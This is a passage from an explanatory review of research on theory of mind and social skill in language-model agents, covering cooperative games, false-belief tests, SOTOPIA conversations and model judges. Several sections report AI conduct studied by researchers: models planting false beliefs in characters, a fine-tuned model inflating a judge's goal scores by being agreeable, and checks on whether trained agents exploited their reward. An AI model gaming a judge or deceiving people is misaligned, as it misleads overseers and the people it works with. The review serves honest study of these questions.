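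Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 for the same model when it played with a copy of itself. The 5.43 it scored with an unfamiliar partner isn't directly comparable, because the two studies count points differently. A team that makes its third mistake keeps its points in Ramesh and colleagues' study but gets zero in the other. DeepSeek-R1's median score in the two-player test was zero, so this rule must account for some of the difference. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

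### Playing well and adapting to a partner

A higher Hanabi score may not show more social skill. The game is arguably largely a test of memory and deduction, and a model may have picked up the rest from strategy guides. The experiments give this view considerable support. When o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep their own notes and no longer received a list of what each card could be, they lost about 3.7 points, although their partners were the same. Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ratings of Hanabi moves. It gained 7.5 points in Hanabi, but it also got better at answering questions about the order of events in long texts, which involves no partner.

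The same model's success rate rose from about 61% to 72% in a group guessing game where ten agents, unable to see one another's guesses, have to propose numbers that add up to a hidden target. The training therefore carried over to another cooperative task, but a general improvement in reasoning could also explain the gain.

Those who think such games do measure social skill can reply that researchers can separate an agent's adaptation to a partner from its general ability. One way is to ask the agent to predict what the partner will do. Dizdarević and colleagues included such a test, using games between real people. The loss in the table grows as an agent gives less probability to the move that the person actually made, so lower is better:

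| Two-player agent | Score with human-like partners | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Trained with an imitator of people | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Imitator of people | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The agent that predicted people best was by far the worst partner. It had copied human moves from a small set of games and presumably went wrong once it reached situations those games didn't cover. The agent in the second row predicted people badly but cooperated well. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring cooperation, and neither measure shows whether an agent adapts its play to its partner.

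Repeated games can show whether an agent adapts to its partner. Suppose an agent meets walkers from all four corridor runs, for ten rounds each. An agent that always keeps left passes half of them and averages 0.5. An agent that starts at random and then copies the side its partner last took gets the first round right half the time and every later round right, for an average of 0.95. Both agents know the game equally well, so the extra 0.45 comes from adapting. In a harder game, scores might also rise through practice, so a tester should swap the partner partway through. An agent that had adapted to the first partner would do worse for a while and then recover.

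Agents that do well in cross-play can still do poorly on such a test. Dizdarević and colleagues cite 2023 work by Nekoei and colleagues in which agents built for zero-shot coordination struggled to adapt to new partners. For language models, the average Hanabi scores don't show whether a model adapts to its partner, because it could earn the same average by noticing its partner's habits or by playing sensibly with everyone.

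## Stating what others believe and acting on it

Most research on theory of mind in language models has asked the models directly what others are thinking, using questions that psychologists first put to children.

In the best-known false-belief test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the ball to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who thinks only about where the ball is will say the box. To answer correctly, the child has to keep track of what Sally saw and expect her to act on a belief that is no longer true. If Sally had watched Anne move the ball, the question would not test this, because a child who ignored Sally's mind would also answer correctly. Wimmer and Perner published the first such test in 1983, and children usually pass from about the age of four. CoinThief did not require an agent to attribute a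 false belief.

### Written tests and transparent bags

Language models started to do well on written versions of these tests in 2023. Kosinski (2024) had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks, so that a model could not repeat answers from its training data. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Strachan and colleagues (2024) collected tests from earlier studies and found that GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal speech.

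*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts both studies and explains why others were not convinced. In one standard story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, failed to account for how this changed the person's belief. Shapira and colleagues compared such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. *ToMBench* (2024) makes the same comparison for models that rely on accidental regularities in a test instead of reasoning about minds.

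A model that fails these tests may still have understood belief in the original stories, but its original scores are now weaker evidence that it did. The failures also come from old models. *FANToM* (2023) noted that step-by-step reasoning improved results, and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more robust on such tests.

### Predicting a partner and responding to it

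A model that answers every question about Sally correctly has shown only that it can talk about her. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this literal theory of mind, the ability to say what another agent believes or wants, or to predict what it will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent rationally. They argue that benchmarks for language models are "broken" because they measure the literal kind, while anyone who lets a model act needs the functional kind. If a child knows that Sally will look in the basket, we assume the child could use this to help or trick her. Riemer and colleagues think we cannot assume the same of a language model.

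They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward an agent misses by not responding to its partner in the best way:

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*}-r_t\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the agent's reward in round t, and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best response to this particular partner would have earned.

In Riemer and colleagues' simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a program that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the program always plays Rock, an agent that always plays Paper wins every round and has no regret. An agent that chooses at random averages 0 points, so its regret is 1 per round. In separate prompts, the model also predicts the program's next move. The researchers then calculated the regret of an imaginary player that always chose the best reply to those predictions.

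| Player | Regret per round | Regret if it followed its own predictions | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning table | 0.083 | 0.039 | 97.4% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.971 | 0.048 | 96.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.542 | 0.050 | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 0.074 | 0.544 | 63.7% |

LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, predicted nearly every move but played hardly better than at random. The table learner, which uses no language and only records what each move has earned, played far better. In the last row, a model trained to reason before answering played very well but predicted badly, so a good score on one measure does not imply a good score on the other. That model played worse against a program that reacted to its moves, with its regret rising to 0.906.

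Random play is the equilibrium strategy in this game, and no opponent can exploit it, so a model that plays randomly might be cautious rather than failing to respond to its opponent. Riemer and colleagues argue that caution makes sense against the worst possible opponent, but not against one that has played Rock fifty times in a row. Their results from the Battle of the Sexes, a cooperative game, support this argument. The two players want to choose the same outing but prefer different ones, so there is little to be cautious about. Mixtral predicted 97.3% of its partner's choices but still lost about 2.1 points per round, ten times as much as the table learner.

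Another objection is that sometimes we only want a prediction. A negotiator may ask a model what the other side is likely to accept and then decide alone. Riemer and colleagues grant this, and it makes calling the benchmarks "broken" sound too strong. The benchmarks are a good test of prediction, but it is a mistake to treat them as evidence of how a model will act. Riemer and colleagues also accept that fine-tuning would easily fix the problem in these games, but point out that companies don't usually retrain a model for each user.

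A more serious difficulty is that a program that always plays Rock has no mind to read. A language model can predict it by continuing a repetitive text, which its training prepared it to do. The learning table also responds well without attributing mental states to anyone. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define the ability by the problem it solves and do not require an agent to represent another's mind. Their definition is coherent, but it makes "functional theory of mind" mean adapting to a partner by any means. Researchers have not settled whether this usage is better than one that requires representing another's mind. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, describe a "ravine" between scientists' and engineers' understanding of the term.

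### A false belief stated and then ignored

Suppose a language agent and its partner have to pack a passport before a taxi arrives. The partner sees the passport on the desk and leaves the room. The agent then moves the passport to a drawer. The agent can send the partner one message, and both score 1 if the passport is in the suitcase in time.

A tester asks the agent where its partner thinks the passport is, and the agent correctly answers, "On the desk." It then uses its message to tell the partner, "The suitcase is open." The partner goes to the desk, finds nothing and is still searching when the taxi leaves. The agent has a perfect literal score but a regret of 1, because the message "It's in the drawer" would have earned the point. "The suitcase is open" might have been a sensible message if the partner had watched the agent move the passport. The agent acted as if the partner had seen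 the move, although it had just said that the partner thought the passport was on the desk.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks of this general kind, set in a simulated three-dimensional house. Two or three agents usually work together. Each has private information, may not enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. Afterwards, the agents answer questions about what the others know. Juneja and colleagues discarded every task that agents could not complete even when each had all the information, so that navigation or clumsy handling of objects would not explain the failures.

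They ran seven models three times on each task in a standard set and a hard set. The table gives single-attempt success rates for the four models with complete runs, and the average for all seven.

| Model | Standard: tasks completed | Standard: belief questions | Hard: tasks completed | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
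| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| All seven | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three attempts, even though the models answered 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. The researchers conclude that models can state what their partners know but cannot reliably use that knowledge.

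The comparison overstates the gap because one figure counts only success in all three attempts, while the other is an average over single attempts. On single attempts the figures are 5.2% and 45.0%, which is still a large gap, but it appears only in the hard set. In the standard set the two averages are almost equal, and both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering the belief questions. The belief questions also seem to have been easier in the hard set, since scores on them more than doubled.

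The low completion rates are partly a result of how the tasks were selected. Another language model wrote the tasks, working from examples that were mostly tasks leading models had failed, and the pipeline kept a new task only if a model failed it with partial information. The belief questions went through no comparable filter. Juneja and colleagues also tested no people, so it is hard to say how well three humans would do with so few messages.

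The transcripts are more convincing than the totals. In one task, an agent knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43, in a kitchen it could not enter. Its two partners did not know which cabinet was right. At step 5, one of them guessed cabinet 40 and told the other to put the frame there. The first agent was looking for other objects and opening drawers, and did not mention cabinet 43 until step 16. By then, the partner that could have moved the frame had run out of messages and the episode was almost over. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to breakdowns like this one, in which a fact did not reach the agent that needed it, or an agent asked a partner to do something the partner could not do.

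### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) removes the house and the messages. In its one-round game, two language agents each receive a profession and the same four words, and have to pick the same word without communicating. For example, one agent might be a chef and the other a gardener, with the words "pan", "spade", "herbs" and "money".

If the chef and the gardener know each other's professions, "herbs" is the natural choice because it suits both. If only the chef knows the other's profession, the gardener has no reason to think of herbs as common ground, so the chef should choose "spade" rather than a cooking word. The gardener, who knows that the partner knows the gardener's profession, should choose "spade" too. If neither knows the other's profession, the best choice is supposed to be "money", which has no special connection with either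 profession. In all three conditions, the prompts tell both players who knows what.

Rocca and colleagues ran 14 models through 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the intended word almost every time in the first two conditions. Most of the others found it in only 20–30% of games in the second, where random choices would produce the intended match in one game out of sixteen. They usually failed because the better-informed player chose its own word or the shared one as if its partner had the same information. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble unless it was prompted to reflect on what its partner knew.

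Gemini 3.1 Pro's win calls for some caution because the model also wrote the scenarios, so the associations between words and professions were its own, and it judged the quality of the models' reasoning. All the players were language models, so the results don't show how often two people would agree. This matters most in the last condition, where the players don't know how the designers chose the list and it isn't obvious that a chef and a stranger would both settle on "money". But in the second condition the right choice follows from what each player knows, so a model that picks its own word there has made a mistake.

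### Making a character believe something

The best results come from the tasks on which GPT-5 outscored people, described in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026). These tasks reverse the false-belief test. The model has to create a false belief itself, rather than read a story in which Anne moves the ball while Sally is away. Its goal might be for Sally to believe the ball is in the basket when it is in the box. It can then send Sally out of the room, move the ball and keep her away. Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or two or three such goals at once.

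Slater and colleagues also turned each task into written questions about a story in which the same beliefs arise. This is a better comparison than the one in EnactToM because the two versions have the same structure. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success on false-belief tasks were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions. At that ratio, a model that passed 90% of the written versions would complete a little over half of the tasks. GPT-5 showed no significant difference between acting and answering, so the gap that Riemer and colleagues found in older models is not a permanent feature of language models.

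Forty people made one attempt each at 15 of the 600 tasks. On the false-belief tasks, they did significantly worse than GPT-5, about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and significantly better than the other four models. The comparison is only approximate because people dragged objects around a screen while the models worked in text, and because anyone who failed two simple practice tasks could not take part, which probably raised the human average.

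### What a failure to act can mean

When an agent ignores what its partner believes, it may have failed to work out the belief, worked it out but not used it, or had a different problem. Experimenters can tell these cases apart by supplying what might be missing and seeing whether the behaviour improves.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) uses stories to test whether models can recognise what a character knows and predict what the character will do. For example, if a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone off, the model must judge whether she knows this and whether she will pay for it or complain. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recognised what characters knew in 99.4% of such stories but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%, while guessing between the two options would have given 50%. The model must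 have favoured the wrong answer, perhaps because it predicted what someone who knew the whole story would do.

A reminder of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%. The model had already been able to state that fact, so much of its failure came from not using it. But 63.2% is not far above guessing, so the reminder did not solve everything. Saxena and colleagues also caution that an improvement after help does not prove the model had the necessary knowledge all along. (Predicting what a character will do is still a question about a story. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) likewise finds such questions harder than direct ones about belief.)

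*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) found a different weakness in a stronger model, GPT-5.4, which seemed to have more trouble inferring an opponent's beliefs than using beliefs it was given. The paper uses a version of hide-and-seek in which two players repeatedly choose between two places. The seeker wins if they choose the same one, and the hider wins if they don't. The opponent is a program that forms beliefs about what the model will do, and the experimenters can read those beliefs exactly. Given only the record of past moves, GPT-5.4 chose the best reply in 66.7% of decisions. Telling it what the opponent believed raised this to 96.3%, though the improvement rests on only 54 decisions in six matches.

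Riemer and colleagues also told LLaMA-3 70B which move its partner was about to make. The model still lost 0.238 points per round in Rock, Paper, Scissors, almost three times as much as the table learner. An agent that knows its partner will play Rock and doesn't play Paper has either failed at the game or, as Riemer and colleagues suspect, lost track of a long prompt. Some of the regret they use to measure functional theory of mind therefore doesn't reflect how well a model understands others.

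People also fail to use what they know about others. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) found that adults who could see what a partner saw still interpreted the partner's words from their own point of view when under pressure, but nobody concluded that adults lack theory of mind. By the same standard, the agent that didn't mention cabinet 43 may have been able to work out that its partners would guess. But that ability is of little help to someone who has to rely on the agent if the agent doesn't use it.

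### What a success can come from

Good play can also come from a simple rule about the other player's past moves. One hide-and-seek opponent repeats its last choice after a win and switches after a loss. A seeker can beat it by assuming it will follow this pattern, without considering what it believes. A model that Xie and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning averaged 38.3 points out of 50 as seeker against this opponent. The model averaged 1.0 against a program that modelled its learning, and lost 8.6 points against GPT-5.4. It had apparently learned a rule that worked against one kind of opponent.

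Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, on examples of good moves. Its scores improved in both roles against the most sophisticated of its six training opponents, though not against all the others. But the scores did not show how poorly it described the opponent's likely moves and beliefs. When asked how likely the opponent was to make each move, the model had more than twice the error of answering "fifty-fifty" every time. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs were also less accurate than a constant guess.

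This explanation does not fit every task. The word game has only one round, so there are no past moves to learn from. A player who always chose the word that suits both professions would succeed when both players know everything and fail when one does not. The characters in the belief-making tasks never act on their own, so they have no habits to exploit either. EnactToM is more vulnerable, because an agent that always sent its private facts to everyone it could reach at the start would have saved the picture frame without considering what anybody believed.

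In a world this simple, tracking beliefs mostly means correctly applying the rule that each character believes whatever they last saw. So even if GPT-5 succeeds by following that rule, this is little reason to doubt that it tracks beliefs. A better reason is that its success depended more on the setting than people's did. Slater and colleagues placed the same goals in a hospital, a hotel, a military base, a government building and a wedding reception. The setting doesn't change who saw what, so an agent that had fully mastered the rule should do equally well in all of them.

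### Whether better scores help the people who use a model

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether models that had improved on the written tests also became more helpful. They applied two prompting methods and two kinds of further training to Llama-3.1-8B, and three of these four methods to GPT-4o. Each method raised scores on existing theory-of-mind benchmarks.

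None brought a significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, physics, programming or editing. GPT-4o's average on one set of problems rose from 83.2% to at most 83.4%, and one trained version of Llama became significantly worse at physics. This is weaker evidence against theory of mind than it may seem, because a model that can work out the answer to a physics question may not need to know anything about the person asking, whereas a tutor needs to know what a pupil has misunderstood.

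Conversations about personal problems are a fairer test, and there the methods did help GPT-4o. One prompting method improved Llama's empathy and listening, but further training lowered its safety and ethics scores. Gong and colleagues then had 100 people discuss problems such as a job crisis with different versions of a model and rank their anonymous replies in each of three rounds. The improvements were often too subtle for participants to notice.

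## Social skill in conversation and who judges it

Most conversations have no score or correct answer, unlike a game of Rock, Paper, Scissors or a question about whether a passport is in a suitcase. Suppose a buyer wants to pay $80 for an antique chair, the owner hopes for $90, and neither knows the other's figure. They may part on good terms without a deal, or agree on a price that one of them regrets, and two onlookers could easily disagree about who handled it better.

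Social skill in conversation is the ability to pursue a goal by talking with someone whose aims and knowledge differ from one's own. It requires functional theory of mind, since a speaker has to act on what the other person wants and knows. It also takes persistence, tact and discretion. To test this skill, someone has to read the conversation and judge how it went, and that judge is often another language model.

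### How SOTOPIA works

The chair example comes from SOTOPIA, a program in which two agents play characters and talk to each other. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write 40 characters and 90 scenarios, which they then checked and corrected. Each character has an occupation, a personality, values and a secret.

At the start of an episode, the program picks a scenario and two characters whose relationship suits it. The relationship determines what each agent can read about the other. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except the other's secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and some public facts, and strangers see nothing. Both agents read a description of the situation, but each reads only its own goal. They then take turns, and on each turn an agent can speak, gesture, perform a physical action, do nothing, or leave. The episode ends when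 one leaves or after 20 turns.

A judge who knows both goals then scores each agent on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Scale | What the judge considers | GPT-4's correlation with people | Agreement among people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | Did the agent get what it wanted? | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | Did it gain or lose materially? | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Did the relationship improve? | 0.56 | 0.16 |
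| Believability | 0 to 10 | Was it natural and in character? | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did it learn something new and important? | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did it break a norm or a law? | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Did it give away what it wanted to hide? | 0.22 | 0.95 |

The last two columns come from about 200 episodes that GPT-4 and crowd workers rated using the same instructions. The correlations are for characters played by models, and 1 would mean that GPT-4's scores rose and fell exactly with the crowd workers' average. κ is 0 when the workers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

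GPT-4's ratings correlated best with human ratings on goals, even when people played the characters (0.78). In those episodes, its correlation for believability fell to 0.27. On secrets, human raters agreed almost perfectly with one another, but GPT-4's ratings barely correlated with theirs. This is probably because leaks were rare, so nearly everyone gave scores close to zero and the correlation depended on a handful of episodes. GPT-4 was also too lenient on secrets and social rules, often scoring agents well above the range of human ratings.

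The overall score is the plain average of the seven scores, which favours pleasant talkers. An agent that got 9 for believability, 2 for improving the relationship and 0 for everything else, including goals, would score 11/7 overall, or about 1.57. That is more than the 1.48 that people gave Llama-2, which averaged 4.27 for goals.

In the original experiment, GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the four players. For achieving goals, it gave itself 7.62, GPT-3.5 6.45, Llama-2 70B 5.38 and the smaller MPT-30B 4.10. Weak partners made the other models perform worse. In one episode, GPT-4 could not find out whether it and Llama-2 had a mutual friend because Llama-2 kept failing to answer the question.

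Zhou and colleagues also had people play 20 of the hardest tasks. When people played with GPT-4, they averaged 5.95 for goals and GPT-4 averaged 4.85. The researchers had picked tasks that were hard for GPT-4 in particular, which biases the comparison in people's favor. Still, the transcripts show a clear difference in bargaining. With a target price of $454 for a phone, a human buyer opened at $400, while GPT-4 sometimes opened at $454, so any haggling pushed the price above its target.

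### One author or two agents

A researcher could also have a single model write the whole conversation, as a playwright would. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared this with two separate agents, using SOTOPIA's scenarios. They added an intermediate condition with two agents that could each read the other's goal and secrets. Each model produced 450 conversations per condition, and GPT-4 scored how far the characters reached their goals:

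| Who writes the conversation | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, each knowing only its own side | 6.95 | 7.49 |
| Two agents, each knowing both sides | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| One model writing both parts | 8.44 | 8.40 |

The single author did best with both models. For Mixtral, knowing both sides accounts for 0.81 of the 0.91-point advantage. For GPT-3.5, it accounts for only 0.50 of 1.49 points, so writing both parts must have helped in some other way.

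In one scenario, strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. Each has a list of friends and instructions not to simply read out the names. Two separate agents have to ask about hobbies and workplaces, or guess. A single author writing both characters can see that Jacob is on both lists, so one character asks, with little lead-up, whether the other knows Jacob. On a scale from 0 at the start of the conversation to 1 at the end, the friend's name first came up at 0.13 on average in the single-author scripts and at 0.39 in conversations between agents.

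In the other scenario, a sale, agents that could read each other's goals still did significantly worse than the single author. A buyer who knows the seller's target still has to persuade the seller, whereas an author can just write that the seller agrees. The single author's scripts ended in a deal 94% of the time, and the conversations between agents did so 30% of the time.

When one model writes both sides of a conversation, its success is therefore weaker evidence of social skill than success between separate agents. It shows that the model can write a plausible story in which two people reach their goals, but neither character had to find anything out or persuade someone who could refuse. People also found these scripts more natural than the agents' conversations, partly because the agents tended to be long-winded.

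The low deal rate between agents may not be a failure either, since a buyer who will pay at most $80 and a seller who will take no less than $90 should both walk away. Zhou and colleagues showed how easily a judge's score can reward agreeing instead. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 of the scripts and had it talk as two separate agents again. Its goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, and its deal rate from 30% to 93%. They think it had mostly learned to be agreeable, not to negotiate. It barely improved in the search for a mutual friend, where agreeing doesn't help. It had learned from the scripts to suggest a name early on, but it could no longer identify the right one.

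Readers cannot always tell which method a study used. Zhou and colleagues had to look through the code of Park and colleagues' 2023 simulation, where they found that an early version generated conversations much as a single author would.

### Who should be told what

In a group, an agent also has to choose its audience. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends SOTOPIA to groups of three to five agents that can post to everyone or send private messages. Each agent's facts are labelled as fit for the whole group, fit only for a private message, or secret. In one of the 160 scenarios, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the personnel officer must not reveal that a certain employee is on protected leave.

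The researchers measured whether agents passed facts to the right people, whether they asked the right people for what they lacked, how soon they got it, and how often they committed a serious breach of privacy. The combined score is a geometric mean, so failing badly at one thing pulls the whole score towards zero. These are some of the results:

| Model and prompt | Telling | Asking | Speed | Privacy violations | Combined |
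|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 9.2% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, with a record of others' beliefs | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 2.7% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5, plain | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 8.1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5, with a coach | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 5.5% | 0.62 |

The "coach" is a separate call to the same model, made before each turn, that works out what the others know and want. GPT-5 with a coach had the best combined score. Both additions improved disclosure and reduced violations, so models could tell people more without leaking more.

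Asking was the weakest skill for every model. In about 80% of the failures, the agent never asked. This figure may overstate the problem, because the measure counts only deliberate questions, and an agent that hears a fact unprompted doesn't need to ask for it. GPT-5's high speed suggests that it often heard what it needed early. In other cases, the failure to ask clearly did harm. Across all models, 15.5% of the conversations with plain prompts ended without anyone learning a single fact they were supposed to find out.

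YS and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o gained from thinking about the other agents or simply from keeping notes. Notes about its own plans raised its combined score to 0.33, while notes of the same length about the others raised it to 0.40. Attention to the others therefore helped, mainly with telling the right people and with how soon agents got the facts they needed. Notes about its own plans were better for asking questions (0.33 against 0.27).

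### Ranking replies and predicting persuasion

Two other benchmarks from 2026 need no judge because they give models fixed answers to choose from. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 137 short situations, set mostly in Chinese contexts, for which experts ranked possible responses. A model sees three of the responses and has to put them in the experts' order. An answer counts only if the whole order is right, so guessing would earn about 17%. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 75.1%, and 14 people averaged 70.4%.

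People did reliably better in only one of the 11 areas, communication, with 51.8% against 42.8%. One response to an item about a first meeting is to bow "at 180 degrees". Ten of the 14 people ranked this last, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 always ranked it second, and GPT-5.5 explained the bow as a sign of politeness. A test that asked only for the best response would have missed this mistake, because everyone chose the same best response.

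But communication has only 12 items, so the nine-point gap is about one item. The models also varied widely on the items about keeping up a conversation over several turns, where Claude Opus 4.7 got everything right and Qwen3.6-Plus got everything wrong. The result is a good reason to check whether models overrate politeness, but it doesn't reliably measure how far they lag behind people. Choosing a reply is also easier than producing one for a partner who then responds.

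*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) uses real arguments from ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. For each of 200 discussions, a model reads the original post and two replies, and must pick the reply that earned the delta. It also answers four-option questions about what the poster will believe, feel and intend after reading a reply.

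| | Persuasive reply | Belief | Emotion | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen-3.5-397B, without reasoning | 76.0% | 80.5% | 41.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 83.0% | 59.0% | 80.5% |
| Average of three people | 60.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 72.5% |

The comparison with people is very rough, since there were only three of them and each judged 20 pairs of replies. The main strength of the test is that the person who had to be persuaded decided the right answer to the first question. (The answers about beliefs, emotions and intentions are less direct, because Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted them from the poster's next message.)

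A model could still pick the right reply without taking this particular poster into account. The winning replies were 56% longer on average, and Zamani and colleagues kept only discussions in which the winner also had more upvotes. A model that can identify a thorough, popular argument would do fairly well. Accuracy fell only modestly when the researchers removed the pairs with the most unequal lengths, so length doesn't fully explain the results. A harder test would use pairs in which one reply had more upvotes but the poster preferred the other.

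### Checking the judge against the outcome

The deal rates showed that a conversation may read as agreeable even when the negotiation was poor. When the terms of a deal are known, the outcome can be scored without a judge. A buyer who aimed for $80 and agreed to $95 missed the target by $15, however friendly the conversation was.

In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) built 22 games whose rules determine the result. In one, two players negotiate how to divide a set of tokens. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half. The token count shows that it let its opponent gain more, although a reader might see a cooperative partner who closes deals. GPT-5-mini still had the highest overall rating of the ten models, so this was a specific weakness rather than general incompetence.

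It is also easy to check whether a model keeps a secret. In the game Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word and give clues to show that they know it, while the remaining player tries to blend in. A program can search the messages for the word. Half of the models gave away their side's secret in this game and in a similar one, Spyfall. Stronger models kept the word out of their clues in Chameleon but often named it in the discussion afterwards, which a judge who read only the clues would have missed.

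He and colleagues also report evidence in favour of model judges. When they scored the games on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions, the judge's ranking of two players matched the actual outcome in 92.5% of comparisons. However, the transcript of a game usually shows who won, so the judge mainly had to read the outcome. Its accuracy could be much lower for a conversation in which two friends grow distant or somebody agrees just to end the discussion.

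A judge can also pay too much attention to the result. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) examined cases where a model judge disagreed with people about whether an agent's reasoning fitted the belief it was supposed to hold. The agents played a game in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. Some agents had to be selfless while maximising their own share, and they produced circular arguments. The judge passed these as long as the final offer was valid.

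Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Arena*, concluded that model judges still differ too much from people, so they paid people to compare the replies of 15 models. The annotators' comments on whether a model stayed in character were fairly balanced between praise and criticism, but their comments on whether it resolved a conflict or got something done were mostly negative. Wang and colleagues infer that role-playing benchmarks may overestimate social intelligence, because models are better at sounding like the character than at doing what the situation requires. However, each model wrote only one reply per scene, so the annotators judged how promising a reply was without seeing its consequences.

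### What biases a model judge

How much a judge prefers longer answers depends on the model and the task. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on a standard set of general chatbot questions and found almost no preference for length, but cautioned that this may not hold elsewhere. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Such preferences could affect results on SOTOPIA, where GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn and people used 16.8.

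A judge may also favour its own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had an average bias of 0.89 rank positions towards its own answers in medical conversations. The bias did not consistently grow or shrink in longer conversations. SOTOPIA's first results don't show the same pattern, although GPT-4 was one of the models it judged. In a sample of episodes that people also rated, GPT-4 scored its own goal completion 0.3 points higher than they did, but scored GPT-3.5's 1.3 points higher and Llama-2's 1.1 points higher.

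Human judges are also an imperfect standard. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) had five people and OpenAI's o4-mini rate how consistent and collaborative 54 conversations were. The model's rankings correlated with the people's at 0.55 and 0.59, about as well as the people agreed with one another. A judge can hardly do better on such questions, which is another reason to prefer measures such as prices and secret words where a scenario allows them.

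The biases are more serious when a judge's scores are also used as training rewards, as in *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), which used GPT-4's ratings to improve social agents. If the judge overrates agreeable replies, training will produce more of them, and the scores will rise even if the agents get no better at reaching their goals. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) checked for this by changing both the judge and the conversation partner after training. The improvement persisted, and the paper concludes that the agent had not simply learned to exploit its reward.

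Changing the partner is a good test of whether an agent's social skill carries over, but changing the judge gives weaker evidence because the new judge may share the old one's biases. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) notes that averaging scores across its own panel of model judges reduces random error but leaves any bias they share. For example, if all the judges give higher scores to conversations that end in agreement, a buyer who accepts every price will score well with each of them.

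## Conventions that arise in groups of language models

SOTOPIA and its successors score each agent in a conversation separately. Some group behavior would not show up in these scores, such as settling on a habit that no agent proposed.

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that a whole group shares although another pattern would have worked just as well, such as keeping left in a corridor. A convention is emergent if it arises from local interactions and nobody specified it for the group. For example, keeping left is emergent if people only ever tried to get past whoever was coming, and after some weeks they all kept left. If they keep left because the building's owner put up a sign telling them to, the convention is not emergent.

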